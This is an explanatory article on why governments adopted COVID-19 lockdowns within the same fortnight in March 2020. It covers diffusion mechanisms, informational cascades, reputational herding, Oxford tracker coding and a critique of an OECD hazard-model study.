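# Cross-national imitation in the spread of COVID-19 lockdowns in 2020

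## The lockdown wave of March 2020 and how it was recorded

In March 2020 most of the world's governments closed schools, banned public gatherings and restricted movement to slow the spread of COVID-19. Most of them acted within about two weeks of one another, although the epidemic had reached them at different times and with very different severity. Public health specialists call such measures non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), meaning measures other than drugs or vaccines. A lockdown is a package of compulsory closures and movement limits.

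Political scientists have asked how much governments were responding to their own epidemics and how much they were copying each other. Copying is one form of policy diffusion, in which one government's choice changes the likelihood that another makes the same choice. The answer matters for later emergencies, including any in which governments must quickly assess, with little evidence, a warning that artificial intelligence systems may cause severe harm.

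### From Wuhan to the wave

Health officials in the Chinese city of Wuhan reported a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. On 30 January 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international public health emergency. At that point there were 82 cases outside China, in 18 countries, according to the WHO's *Timeline - COVID-19* (2020). Wuhan had already gone into lockdown on 23 January, according to the table of national responses in *Indirect implications of COVID-19 prevention strategies on non-communicable diseases*. Shen and Vega (2025) point out in *Diffusion by Leadership* that few other governments took containment measures straight after the WHO's declaration.

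Europe's lockdowns began in Italy, where the government sealed off eleven municipalities on 22 February. *The impact of Covid-19 lockdown on the gender gap*, a study of the Italian labour market, reports that the prime minister signed a national school closure on 4 March, effective the next day, and that on 8 March, with 5,800 confirmed cases and 233 deaths in the country, the government extended the quarantine zone to all of Lombardy and 14 other provinces, home to more than 16 million people. A decree of 9 March put the whole country into lockdown (*Early Warning Approach to Identify Positive Cases of SARS-CoV-2 in School Settings*, 2025). The decree's entry in a United Nations legal database gives its term as 10 March to 3 April (UNEP, *Decreto del Presidente del Consiglio dei Ministri del 9 marzo 2020*, 2020).

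On 11 March the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, described the outbreak as a pandemic. The word carried no legal obligations, unlike the emergency declaration in January. Within five days, by Shen and Vega's count, 31 countries had closed their schools and 46 had cancelled public events. More governments took these steps in those five days than in the nearly two and a half months before, but it is harder to establish whether the declaration prompted them.

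Of the five measures in Shen and Vega's study, school closure spread fastest. They count 157 countries that closed their schools within 56 days of the first to do so, 140 of them within a month. Thirteen closed their schools before recording a case. Workplace closure spread slowest, but 104 governments still ordered it within 80 days. Forty-one countries took at least one of the five measures before their first recorded case, on average more than two weeks ahead of it. By comparison, a set of hospital financing reforms that diffusion scholars had studied earlier took 18 years to spread among rich countries.

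Other counts are similar. *The global viralization of policies* (Nazif-Muñoz, Peña and colleagues, 2021) covers events until 1 June 2020 and reports national school closures in 165 countries. It lists fourteen that closed schools before their first case, including Botswana, El Salvador, Malawi and Myanmar.

Oswald, Suchak and Malleson (2023), in *An agent-based model of the 2020 international policy diffusion*, put the share of countries with stringent measures at about 8% on 1 March and above 90% by the end of the month. These percentages need some care because the paper's 164-country simulation counts a country as locked down once its school closures reach the top of the scale, so "lockdown" there effectively means closed schools. Oswald and colleagues defend this simplification by showing that the adoption curves for the various measures correlate above 0.9. But any two curves that climb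 from near zero to a plateau in the same month will correlate strongly, so the correlation does not establish that each country adopted all the measures.

Similar care is needed with the best-known figure, which covers the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) found that almost 80% of OECD countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks in March. They plotted five measures: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement within the country, and running public information campaigns, which restrict nobody. The figure is evidence that countries acted at strikingly similar times, but it does not mean that four-fifths of the OECD ordered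 people to stay at home.

### Why the timing is puzzling

The epidemics behind these decisions differed greatly in size. In the WHO's media briefing of 11 March (2020), Tedros reported more than 118,000 cases in 114 countries, with over 90% of them in four countries. The other 110 had fewer than 12,000 cases between them. Another 81 countries had reported no cases, and 57 had reported ten or fewer. So just before the wave, about 70% of countries had at most ten known cases.

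A government may have good reason to close schools before an outbreak, since prevention has to come early to work. But that doesn't explain why the same fortnight would have been the right time nearly everywhere. Closing too late can leave hospitals overwhelmed, while closing too early prolongs the disruption and uses up public patience before the outbreak arrives. For this reason, as Sebhatu and colleagues note, epidemiologists had advised governments to time their measures to their own circumstances. OECD members differed in the age of their populations, the readiness of their hospitals and their case numbers.

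In data from Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues, countries reported their first case an average of 62 days after 31 December 2019, around 2 March, and closed their schools after an average of 77 days, around 17 March. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely dates spread around their average, was 18 days for first cases and only 7 for closures. If every government had waited a fixed time after its first case, the closure dates would have been as spread out as the first-case dates. Instead, countries closed their schools on similar dates after very different waits.

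Hale, Angrist and colleagues, in *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, found the same pattern across 183 countries and a wider range of measures. Nearly all of these countries moved to a high level of response within the same two weeks in mid-March. Most did so before their tenth death, and many before their tenth recorded case. Governments also introduced the measures in a similar order. Their responses diverged later, when they lifted restrictions and, in some cases, reimposed them. Hale and colleagues suggest that countries "may have observed their neighbors, or the global response, and reacted in concert", but they do not test this explanation.

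### The Oxford tracker

Much of what researchers know about the wave comes from a single dataset, the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker. The Blavatnik School of Government at the University of Oxford began it in March 2020, at first mainly with its own postgraduate students. More than 400 volunteers eventually contributed. They read press releases, official briefings and news reports and entered what they found for each country and day. A second coder reviewed the entries.

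The tracker covers 19 kinds of policy, most of them on ordinal scales, where a higher number means a stricter measure but the steps need not be equal in size. For schools, 0 means no measure, 1 a recommendation to close, 2 compulsory closure for some levels of schooling and 3 compulsory closure for all. Coders enter a measure from the day it takes effect, not the day a government announces it. Studies that use the tracker therefore mostly date adoption to the day a measure came into force, which for Italy's national lockdown means 10 March rather than 9 March, when it was announced. A one-day difference would hardly matter for most laws, but it matters more here because most of the world acted within fourteen days.

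For many policies coders also set a flag, marking the measure as "general" if it applies throughout the country and "targeted" if it applies only in part of it. The tracker's best-known product, the stringency index, combines levels and flags into a score from 0 to 100. It averages nine indicators: eight kinds of closure and movement limit, plus public information campaigns. Each indicator's score on a given day is

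I = 100 × (v − 0.5 × (F − f)) / N

where v is the level of the measure and N the top of its scale. F is 1 for indicators that carry a flag and 0 for those that do not, and f is 1 for a general measure and 0 for a targeted one. A country with no measure scores 0, and so does a country for which the information is missing.

If a government closes every school in the country, the policy is coded as level 3 out of 3 and the indicator stands at 100. If only one province closes all its schools, the coder still enters a 3, because the tracker records the strictest policy in force anywhere in the country. The flag for limited geographic scope then subtracts half a point, which lowers the indicator to 100 × 2.5 / 3, or about 83. A national recommendation to close schools scores only 33. Because the stringency index averages nine indicators, the difference between closing schools in one province and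 closing them nationwide is less than two points on the index. Hale and colleagues warn against reading much into single-digit movements for this reason.

The rule suits epidemiologists, who want to know how strict the measures were where the outbreak was, but it is awkward for studying imitation. A country in which one region has acted looks almost the same as one in which the national government has, so a chart of top-level measures can make the world seem more uniform than it was. Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own data and give the example of Germany, where the federal states mostly control schools. The rule can also shift dates. France's first provincial closures came on 7 March and the national decision on 16 March, so a count that treated the first provincial closures as national would date the French decision nine days too early.

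Researchers can avoid this by counting only nationwide measures, as Sebhatu and colleagues do, or only national decisions, as Shen and Vega do. But that distorts in the opposite direction. The United States, Russia and Australia closed schools state by state or region by region, so on a national count they never closed them. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues reran their analysis using the date on which the last state or province closed, and got consistent results. The counts of 157 and 165 countries include only national decisions, so although regional coding may exaggerate the uniformity of March 2020, it did not create the wave.

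Countries with the same score could also have different rules. Britain and France both had stay-at-home orders at the second-highest level in spring 2020, but France required people to fill in a form to leave the house and Britain did not. The tracker also doesn't measure enforcement or compliance. Hale and colleagues compared it with a rival dataset, CoronaNet. The two match well on how a given country's response rose and fell over time (an average correlation of 0.85) but poorly on how countries compare with one another (0.275). Hale and colleagues attribute the poor match to CoronaNet's method, which scores each country relative to what others are doing at the time. Even so, the mismatch is a reason to trust the tracker more on when a government tightened its rules than on whether it was stricter than its neighbour.

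### Event-history analysis and the hazard ratio

Adoption curves show how fast a measure spread, but not which governments moved sooner or what those governments had in common. Most studies of the wave address those questions with event-history analysis, which medical researchers call survival analysis because they use it to study how long patients live.

The method follows each country from a starting date until it adopts the measure. On any day the countries that have not yet adopted are "at risk" of doing so, and the hazard is the rate at which they adopt. A country that adopts drops out of the group. One that has still not adopted when the study ends is "censored": the researchers do not know when, or whether, it would have acted, but they do know that it held out that long, and the model uses this information. In the version that Sebhatu and colleagues and Shen and Vega use, the Cox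 model, the hazard on day t is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

where h₀(t) is a baseline rate that all countries share, x is some characteristic of the country, such as its population density, and β is the strength of the association, which the model estimates. The Cox model makes no assumption about how the baseline rises and falls, a convenience when adoption is close to zero for weeks and then surges.

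Studies usually report results as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio is the factor by which a variable multiplies the chance that a country without a lockdown adopts one on a given day. Suppose that 5% of the remaining countries without some characteristic adopt each day. If the characteristic has a hazard ratio of 2, about 10% of the remaining countries with it adopt each day. After ten days, roughly 40% of the first group and 64% of the second will have adopted. The second group's total is less than double the first's because the ratio applies to the daily rate. When nearly every country eventually adopts, a high ratio shows up mainly as earlier adoption dates.

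A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means slower adoption. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues, using a related model, report a ratio of 0.64 for each standard-deviation increase in an index of readiness to respond to epidemics, so a country one standard deviation better prepared closed its schools at about two-thirds the rate of an otherwise similar one. When a variable is a count, the ratio applies to each additional unit and compounds. If each neighbour that had already closed its schools multiplied a government's daily chance of closing by 1.2, three would multiply it by 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.7.

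Much depends on when a study begins tracking each country. Sebhatu and colleagues begin on the day a country reports its first case. Their model therefore excludes the decisions of governments that acted earlier, which are the decisions that a country's own case counts explain least. Shen and Vega begin when the whole region a country belongs to reaches ten cases, so their analysis includes governments that closed schools with no cases of their own.

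## How one government's decision can change another's

If a hazard model shows that governments were more likely to close their schools once their neighbours had, several different processes could explain the result, and not all of them are policy diffusion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) write in *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, that diffusion occurs when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". The influence may pass through an international organisation or a private body. *Transnational diffusion* extends the idea to other levels of government, so it would also cover German federal states that watched one another before closing their schools.

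"Conditioned" is broader than "copied" because it also covers a government that keeps its schools open because it saw a neighbour's closure go badly. The burden of proof lies with anyone who claims diffusion. Simmons and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that each government decides alone, according to conditions at home, and they expect researchers to show that those conditions cannot fully explain the timing.

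### What a neighbour's school closure can change

Imagine a government with a handful of cases at home. The country next door has just closed its schools.

The government may learn from a neighbouring country by waiting to see whether infections there fall, and closing its own schools if they do. Ideally, decision-makers start with an estimate of how likely a measure is to work and revise it as results come in. They can still reach the wrong conclusion, and Simmons and colleagues note that officials often look at a few conspicuous successes instead of all the evidence. Researchers test for learning by checking whether measurable success in one country raises the chance of adoption elsewhere. The success of a school closure takes weeks to show, because people infected before the closure continue to fall ill after it.

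Governments had a little time to learn from each other in early 2020, although Shen and Vega conclude in *Diffusion by Leadership* that they had none. By early March, several weeks into Wuhan's lockdown, China's reported new cases had dropped steeply, so other governments could have learned that a very strict lockdown works. It was still too early to learn from Italy what closing schools would achieve.

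Alternatively, the government may imitate its neighbour, closing its schools because the neighbour has, without waiting for results. Simmons and colleagues call this emulation and explain it partly by culture, saying that governments copy countries they regard as peers, often ones that share their language, religion or history, even when they cannot tell whether copying will help them. But a government can also have good reasons to copy, including the three below.

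Competition works through trade and investment. In the usual account, one country cuts a tax or a regulation, investors start to favour it, and its rivals follow to avoid losing business. School closures have nearly the opposite effect, because parents at home with their children work less. A government worried about its rivals would have had a reason to stay open while its neighbour took the economic loss, so competition explains the closures of March 2020 poorly. It explains reopening better, because once one holiday destination admits tourists, others nearby lose business by staying closed.

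Coercion requires a stronger party, such as a powerful neighbour or a lender, that wants schools closed and can penalise refusal. A researcher who alleges coercion has to identify that party, show that it favoured the policy and trace how it applied the pressure. The WHO has no such power over its members. *The value conflict between freedom and security* (Saam, Friedrich and Engelhardt, 2022), a study of pandemic policy in 40 countries, suggests, without testing the idea, that WHO announcements may still have amounted to coercion for some poorer countries when other international bodies offered money alongside them.

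An international body can also influence governments without coercing them. Shen and Vega reserve the term "leadership" for cases in which an organisation or government deliberately promotes a policy and others adopt it because they trust the promoter's expertise. Their example is the WHO's pandemic declaration of 11 March. If leadership were the only influence, the government in the example would close its schools on the WHO's advice even if the neighbour's were still open. This would not strictly count as diffusion under the definition given by Simmons and colleagues, which requires a prior choice by another country.

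The neighbour's closure can also change the epidemic itself through physical spillover. If it slows infection next door, fewer infected commuters cross the border and the government has less need to close its own schools, but if it sends families across the border to places that are still open, the government has more need to do so. Both cases count as diffusion because the neighbour's choice affected the government's decision, even though the government did not copy it.

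Neighbouring governments can adopt the same measure without influencing each other. If the virus crosses the border and cases rise in both countries, both may close their schools, and the data will look almost the same as if one had copied the other. Many diffusion studies rely on adoption density, the number of countries in a government's region that have already adopted a measure. That number rises whether governments are copying each other or responding separately to the same outbreak.

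### How a common alarm differs

A common alarm is a signal that prompts many governments to act at once without any of them influencing another. Economists who study financial markets make the same distinction. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) use the term "spurious herding" for investors who act alike because they face similar decisions with similar information, as when everybody sells shares because interest rates have jumped. In genuine herding, an investor who would otherwise have stayed out buys because others are buying.

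For school closures, the equivalent test is what the government would have done on the same day, with the same news, if the neighbour's schools had stayed open. Nobody can observe that, and Bikhchandani and Sharma warn that it may be impossible to separate the two kinds of herding in practice. Researchers can at best control for the public information that everyone received and check whether governments' decisions still look similar.

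Distinguishing diffusion from a response to a common alarm was especially hard in March 2020 because news of the epidemic and news of other governments' measures often arrived together. On 9 March, the world heard both that Italy's epidemic was overwhelming its hospitals and that its government was locking down the country. Governments that acted because of the news about hospitals were responding to a common alarm, while any that acted because of Italy's lockdown were taking part in diffusion, even if a hundred others did so on the same day.

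Saam and colleagues point out that national pandemic plans already provided for school closures, so governments that closed schools at the same time may each have been following their own plan. The plans did not provide for border closures, so similar timing in those is better evidence of diffusion. School closure, however, has the fullest record of any measure, and several studies of the wave depend on it.

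### Copying for information

A government may copy others because they might know something it does not. The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a model of this process in 1992. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presented another, developed independently. In both models, rational people who watch each other can all settle on the wrong choice. The second model is easier to work through.

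Suppose closing schools now is either right for every country or wrong for every country, and the two are equally likely at first. Governments decide one after another. Each has a private signal, such as confidential advice from its epidemiologists, that is right two times in three. The errors in these signals are independent. Each government sees what earlier governments did, but not the advice they received. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own signal.

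The first government has only its own signal, so it acts on that. The second can infer the first government's signal from its decision. If the two signals agree, the second government makes the same choice. If they disagree, they cancel out, and under the tie rule the second government follows its own signal. The second government therefore always acts on its own signal, and anyone watching can work out both signals from the two decisions.

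Now suppose that both have closed their schools and that the third government's advisers are against closing. It knows of two signals in favour and one against. By Bayes' rule, the probability that closing is right is

(2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3) / (2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 × 2/3) = 2/3

so it closes its schools despite the advice. It would also have closed them if its advisers had been in favour, which means that its decision gives the fourth government no new information. The fourth is in exactly the position the third was in, and it closes too, as does every government after it. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

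If the first two governments disagree, their signals cancel out and the third starts afresh, as though it were the first. The outcome therefore depends on the first pair to agree. Both members of a pair are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both are wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree. Among the pairs that agree, the share that are wrong is

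(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

and so the whole line settles on the wrong choice one time in five. It usually happens early. The chance that ten governments have decided without starting a cascade is (4/9)⁵, or less than 2%.

For most of the governments, an error rate of one in five is an improvement, because each would be wrong one time in three if it relied on its own advisers. Copying therefore makes sense for each of them, but it wastes information they hold collectively. If 101 governments pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than one time in a thousand. The error rate also depends on what undecided governments do. In the original paper, they toss a coin, which makes the second government's decision less informative and raises the error rate to two in seven, not much better than if each government ignored the others.

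Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that later deciders do better when the first decider is slightly less accurate than them, rather than slightly more. Suppose the first government's signal is right 70% of the time and every other government's is right two times in three. The second government then does best to copy the first, whatever its own advisers say, and so does every government after it. They are all wrong 30% of the time, whereas later governments would be wrong about 20% of the time if the first were slightly less accurate than the rest. If governments in March 2020 took Italy to be the best informed among them, a hundred closures after Italy's may have added little information to Italy's own.

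A cascade rests on little evidence, so a little new evidence can end it as quickly as it formed. Suppose a hundred governments have closed their schools, and then a report suggests that closing is a mistake. If the report is as reliable as a single government's private signal, it cancels one of the two signals on which the cascade rests. The next government whose advisers oppose closing then has evenly balanced evidence, and it keeps its schools open.

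Governments in 2020, however, could see much of the evidence behind one another's decisions, including case counts and hospital admissions. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of the research that followed the original models, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) explain that people eventually settle on the right choice when they can see one another's evidence as well as their actions. This weakens the case for a cascade but does not remove it. Bikhchandani and Sharma observe that even when all the data are public, people form private judgements about how far to trust them, and in March 2020 nobody knew how many infections the official counts had missed.

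The assumption of independent errors is also doubtful. Many governments relied on the same early data from China and on similar epidemic models. If two governments ordered closures based on the same forecast, a third that treated their decisions as independent evidence would be too confident. The right policy also varied by country. Closing schools could be right for Italy but premature for Botswana, so a government looking for information should have given most weight to countries whose outbreaks resembled its own.

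### Copying to avoid blame

Scharfstein and Stein (1990) argue in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that concern for reputation can also lead to copying. Company managers may imitate other managers' investments even when their own information points the other way, because a bad decision does less damage to a manager's reputation if others made it too.

The argument also applies to ministers. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) works through a simple version of the model, and its formulas give the figures below. In this version, half of all ministers are competent, but neither they nor the voters know which. Competent ministers receive a signal that is right two times in three, while incompetent ministers receive one that is right half the time. Competent ministers all receive the same signal because they observe the same information, whereas incompetent ministers make unrelated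 errors.

The first minister's signal favors closing the schools, so the first minister closes them. The second minister's signal is against closing. Later everyone finds out whether closing was right, and voters reassess the second minister's competence, assuming each minister followed their own signal. Voters give a second minister who also closed schools a 63% chance of being competent if closing proves right and 55% if it proves wrong. They give one who kept schools open a 44% chance if that decision proves right and 22% if it proves wrong.

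In this example, a minister's reputation is better after making the same wrong decision as another minister than after making the right decision alone. Two competent ministers would never have disagreed, so disagreement is evidence of incompetence. Keynes made much the same observation about investors' reputations in 1936. With one signal for closing and one against, the second minister thinks closing is as likely to be right as wrong. The minister can therefore expect a reputation of 33% from deciding honestly and 59% from copying. Voters who recognise this incentive will learn nothing from a minister who copies and will leave their estimate at 50%, which is still better for the minister than 33%.

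Scharfstein and Stein thought that their result required competent people to make the same errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original article, prove that it usually does not. Suppose that ministers' signals are independent, and that closing schools seems somewhat more likely to be right than wrong before anyone acts. One minister closes schools. The next minister's signal is against closing, but it only cancels out the first minister's signal, so closing still seems more likely to be right. The second minister wants to look like someone whose signal was right, and so closes schools too. Ottaviani and Sørensen also show that concern for reputation can produce copying where a search for information would not, and vice versa.

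The decision-makers in these models care only about reputation, whereas a minister who closes schools also has to consider children's education, the economy and the number of deaths. Blame is therefore better understood as one pressure among several, and it can discourage action as well as encourage it. In February 2020, hardly any government outside Asia had closed its schools, so a minister who did so would have been alone in the mistake if the closure turned out to be unnecessary. By the middle of March, that risk had shifted to ministers who had kept schools open.

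There is some evidence that ministers thought about blame. Saam and colleagues quote Moshe Kahlon, then Israel's finance minister, who expected a national inquiry and said that no one would want to explain "why there are Israeli corpses". But Kahlon was talking about blame for deaths, not for acting differently from other countries. Fear of an inquiry into deaths would push a government towards early closure whatever other countries did. It leads to copying only if the inquiry is likely to ask why the government did not do what its neighbours did.

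In principle, researchers can distinguish copying to avoid blame from copying to learn by studying decision-makers who rely on the same sources. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, which models the blame motive among stock analysts, predicts that experts copy more when their information is highly correlated. In a cascade, by contrast, people who know they share sources should copy less, since they learn less from each further decision. The analyst model also predicts that experts with high reputations copy less, because they trust their own judgement more and can better survive a mistake. If that holds for politics, governments that were popular and secure in early 2020 should have been less inclined to follow their neighbours.

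### Copying what has proved feasible

Another country's decision can also show that a measure is possible. A government may believe that a lockdown would slow infection but doubt that citizens would obey it, that courts would allow it or that shops would stay stocked. Wuhan's lockdown did little to settle such doubts in democracies, because the Chinese state can enforce a lockdown in ways they cannot. Italy's lockdown did more. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who advised the British government, later said that Italy's example had changed his view of what was possible in Europe.

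A government that watches whether people elsewhere comply with a lockdown is doing something close to learning, and it can see compliance within days. France's national school closure took effect six days after Italy's national lockdown, which was long enough to see whether Italians were staying at home but too short to see whether the lockdown had reduced infections. A government that acts at this point is imitating, because it adopts the measure before anyone knows its effect on infections.

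Foreign evidence that a measure is feasible should matter more for some measures than for others. Every country closes its schools for holidays, so no government needed a foreign example to know it could close them, but few had ever ordered their whole population to stay at home. If feasibility were the main reason for copying, governments would have followed one another more closely on stay-at-home orders than on school closures. They would also have looked mainly to countries with similar political systems, where compliance was a better guide to how their own citizens would behave.

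### What each mechanism predicts

Nobody can observe a government's motives directly, so researchers look for patterns that one mechanism would produce and another would not. The most obvious is speed. In earlier cases collected by Shen and Vega, flat taxes took 21 years to spread among post-communist countries competing for foreign investors, and campaigners for women's suffrage needed more than 80 years to reach the point at which the norm began to spread quickly. These comparisons need caution because tax reforms are less urgent than epidemics and take longer to show results. Even so, learning from neighbours' results can't easily explain a wave of lockdowns that covered most of the world in two weeks. Imitation, leadership and a common alarm can all work within days, so speed does not help to distinguish between them.

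The shape of the adoption curve is weak evidence of how a policy spread. Diffusion typically produces an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a plateau. Oswald and colleagues report that an earlier simulation, by Ring in 2014, produced S-curves from learning and competition but rather flat curves from coercion and emulation. Taken literally, that result would count against imitation in March 2020, but Oswald and colleagues' own simulation produces a steep rise with mimicry as its main mechanism. An S-curve can also arise when governments don't influence each other, if they respond to the same alarm after different delays.

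Imitation is easier to distinguish from a shared reaction to the same news if we know whom governments followed and whether they also followed one another in lifting restrictions. In March 2020, news of the danger reached every capital within a few days, but there was no equivalent announcement that the danger had passed. If governments also reopened when their neighbours did, after accounting for their own case numbers, shared alarm would be a less convincing explanation for the timing of the reopenings.

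The table gives the predictions for each mechanism acting alone. In practice a government could have had several of these reasons at once.

| Mechanism | Speed | Whom governments follow | Does success elsewhere matter? | Does lifting measures spread too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Weeks at the earliest, often years | Countries with good results and similar conditions | Yes, it is the reason for adopting | Yes, if countries that reopen keep infections low |
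| Imitation for information | Days, once a few have acted | Early movers that seem well informed | No, the decision itself serves as evidence | Yes, and possibly very suddenly |
| Imitation to avoid blame | Days, once peers have acted | Countries with which voters and the press make comparisons | Little | Yes, but few want to go first |
| Imitation of what is feasible | Days | Countries with similar politics and public attitudes | Only success in getting people to comply | Little, since reopening needs no proof that people will obey |
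| Competition | Months to years | Rivals for trade, investment or tourism | Yes, commercial success | Yes, probably more than adoption does |
| Coercion | Depends on the pressure applied | A powerful state or lender | No | Only if the stronger party wants it |
| Leadership | Days to weeks | A trusted organisation or government | No, trust in expertise takes its place | Only if the leader recommends it |
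| Physical spillover | As fast as infections change | Countries across busy borders, by closing or by staying open | Only through its effect on infections at home | Possibly, in either direction |
| Common alarm | As fast as the news travels | Nobody | No | Only if the alarm fades everywhere at once |

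## The OECD study that found governments following their neighbours

In August 2020, the journal PNAS published an analysis by Sebhatu and colleagues of when OECD governments adopted measures against COVID-19 that spring. A government was more likely to adopt a measure if more countries in its region already had it, while the number of deaths at home did not predict well when it would act. Sebhatu and colleagues concluded that governments had followed one another.

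### The predictions and the data

Sebhatu and colleagues expected a government to adopt a measure faster if more of its neighbours had done so. They considered following neighbours a more specific sign of copying, because the number of adopters across the whole OECD could reflect common alarm just as easily. Governments know more about what happens in nearby countries and find it more relevant. They are also more likely to look slow compared with a country next door than with one on another continent.

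They also expected more democratic countries to act more slowly, although they saw arguments on both sides. Elected leaders depend on public approval, which could push them to act quickly against an obvious danger. But they also have to deal with opposition parties, courts and a free press, and voters can punish them for unpopular restrictions.

The sample was the 36 countries that belonged to the OECD in March 2020. Sebhatu and colleagues chose them because they had similar economies, institutions and health systems, so a closure would cost each roughly the same. They added that any influence on timing other than the epidemic would be harder to detect among such similar countries. This argument is fair for democracy, which varies little within the OECD, but less convincing for copying, because rich democracies with close ties may copy one another more than other countries do.

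The data run from 15 January to 30 March 2020 and come mainly from the Oxford tracker. Sebhatu and colleagues' main model covers the same five measures as their chart of the March wave, from school closures to public information campaigns. They left out the closure of public transport, which only nine OECD countries had ordered nationwide. They counted a closure or restriction only if it was compulsory and applied to the whole country. With 36 countries and five measures, there were 180 possible adoptions, and the model includes 138. The other 42 either had not happened by 30 March or had happened before the country's first case, which is when the model starts following that country.

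Sebhatu and colleagues analysed all five measures in a single Cox model, in which a government could be at risk of adopting several at once. They calculated adoption density separately for each measure, so the density for school closures counted only other countries' school closures. Pooling the measures provides more data, but the 138 adoptions were not 138 separate decisions, because governments often ordered several measures together. The standard errors allow for related decisions within a country, but not for those among countries in the same region, which went through the same wave of adoptions. The confidence intervals are therefore probably too narrow.

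### What counts as a neighbour

The "neighbours" in the study are the other OECD members in a country's region. Sebhatu and colleagues used a United Nations classification but merged some of the smaller regions, which left Northern, Western, Southern and Eastern Europe, Asia and the Pacific, and the Americas. By the UN's definitions, Northern Europe has ten OECD members, including Britain and the Baltic states, while Eastern Europe and the Americas have four each.

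Grouping countries by region is a crude way to measure which governments were watching each other. Canada, Mexico and the United States count as Chile's neighbours, and Israel's include Japan and New Zealand. France, Austria and Switzerland border Italy, but the UN places them in Western Europe and Italy in Southern Europe, so Italy's school closure does not add to their adoption density. If governments across Europe were reacting mainly to Italy, most of that influence would not appear in the regional count.

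Some of the counts also seem to be wrong. The paper's charts of how quickly each country adopted four of the measures have no data point for Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania or Luxembourg. All four countries closed their schools. *Timing, extent and outcomes of public health measures in the first wave*, a comparison of OECD countries, lists only Australia, Iceland and Sweden as having kept primary schools open. Estonia and Latvia proclaimed lockdowns on 12 March and Lithuania four days later, according to *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Families*. *Lockdown and Children’s Well-Being* describes how Estonia's whole education system moved to distance learning.

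If the model treated these four countries as never having acted, the error could have biased the result in either direction. The four governments would appear to have held out while others in their regions adopted, which would make neighbours look less influential. But the other countries in Northern and Western Europe would appear to have had fewer adopters around them than they did, which could exaggerate the influence of each adopter the model counted. Sebhatu and colleagues published their data and code, so other researchers can correct the dates and rerun the model.

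### The main estimates

These are the clearest associations in the model with all the predictors, plus the estimate for deaths. Sebhatu and colleagues give the intervals for adoption density and democracy, and the other intervals are calculated from the standard errors.

| Predictor | Change in the predictor | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption density | One more adopter in the region | 1.32 | 1.13 to 1.54 |
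| Electoral democracy | One more point on a scale of 0 to 100 | 0.939 | 0.881 to 0.999 |
| Population density | One log unit, or about 2.7 times as many people per square kilometre | 2.01 | 1.48 to 2.72 |
| Hospital beds | One more bed per 1,000 people | 0.70 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| Income inequality | One more point on the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 100 | 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.92 |
| Deaths | One more death per 100,000 people | 0.10 | 0.01 to 1.40 |

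A country's income per head, tax revenue, share of people over 65 and share living in cities had no clear association with timing. The result for age is surprising because older people were in much more danger from the virus.

A ratio of 1.32 means that each additional adopter in the region raised a government's daily chance of adopting by 32%. Five more adopters multiply it by 1.32⁵, or about 4. If a government had a 2% chance of closing its schools on a given day when no other country in its region had closed them, it would have about an 8% chance once five had. Its chance of closing them within a week would rise from 13% to 44%. At the ends of the 95% interval, five more adopters would multiply the daily chance by 1.9 or 8.6.

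This calculation relies on the model's assumption that every adopter has the same effect, so that the fifth school closure in a region raises the chance of another by the same proportion as the first. In practice the effect may change as closures accumulate. In a pure informational cascade, later closures provide no new information and should add little. If ministers fear being the last to act, later closures could matter more than early ones. A single average ratio cannot show whether the effect grew or shrank.

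It also allows for governments that did not follow their neighbours. In an article for the Stockholm School of Economics, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues contrast Finland, which closed schools and quarantined its capital, with Sweden, which was reluctant to close all its schools and workplaces or ban movement within the country. The two countries share a border and belong to the same region, so their governments had almost the same neighbours to follow.

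The Stockholm article presents the estimates as percentages in one chart: 100% faster adoption for population density, 30% faster for neighbours' adoptions, 30% slower for hospital beds and 6% slower for democracy. These percentages depend on the units, so they don't show that population density mattered three times as much as neighbours or that democracy hardly mattered. Two or three more adopters in the region go with as large a change as one log unit of population density. The 6% for democracy is for one point on the index, and a ten-point increase goes with roughly half the daily chance of adoption (0.939¹⁰ ≈ 0.53).

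Domestic deaths were such a poor predictor that the estimate is hard to interpret. Taken at face value, a ratio of 0.10 means that governments with more deaths were much slower to act, but the interval is wide enough to include a modest association in the opposite direction. The unit, one death per 100,000 people, is also very large for this stage of the epidemic. It equals a hundred deaths in a country of ten million, and Hale and colleagues found that most governments moved to a high level of response before their tenth death. The death rate was therefore close to zero for most of the decisions in the model and could not have distinguished early adopters from late ones. By late March, when deaths were rising fast, only the more reluctant governments had yet to adopt a measure, which may explain why the ratio falls below 1.

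Sebhatu and colleagues suggest that governments may have adopted the measures as a precaution instead of waiting for a national epidemic. If so, the weak result for deaths is not evidence of copying, because a government that acts early to prevent deaths will have few deaths when it acts. Confirmed cases are a better test, since they rise earlier. The main results stayed the same when Sebhatu and colleagues replaced deaths with cases, and again when they recorded only whether a country had at least ten cases.

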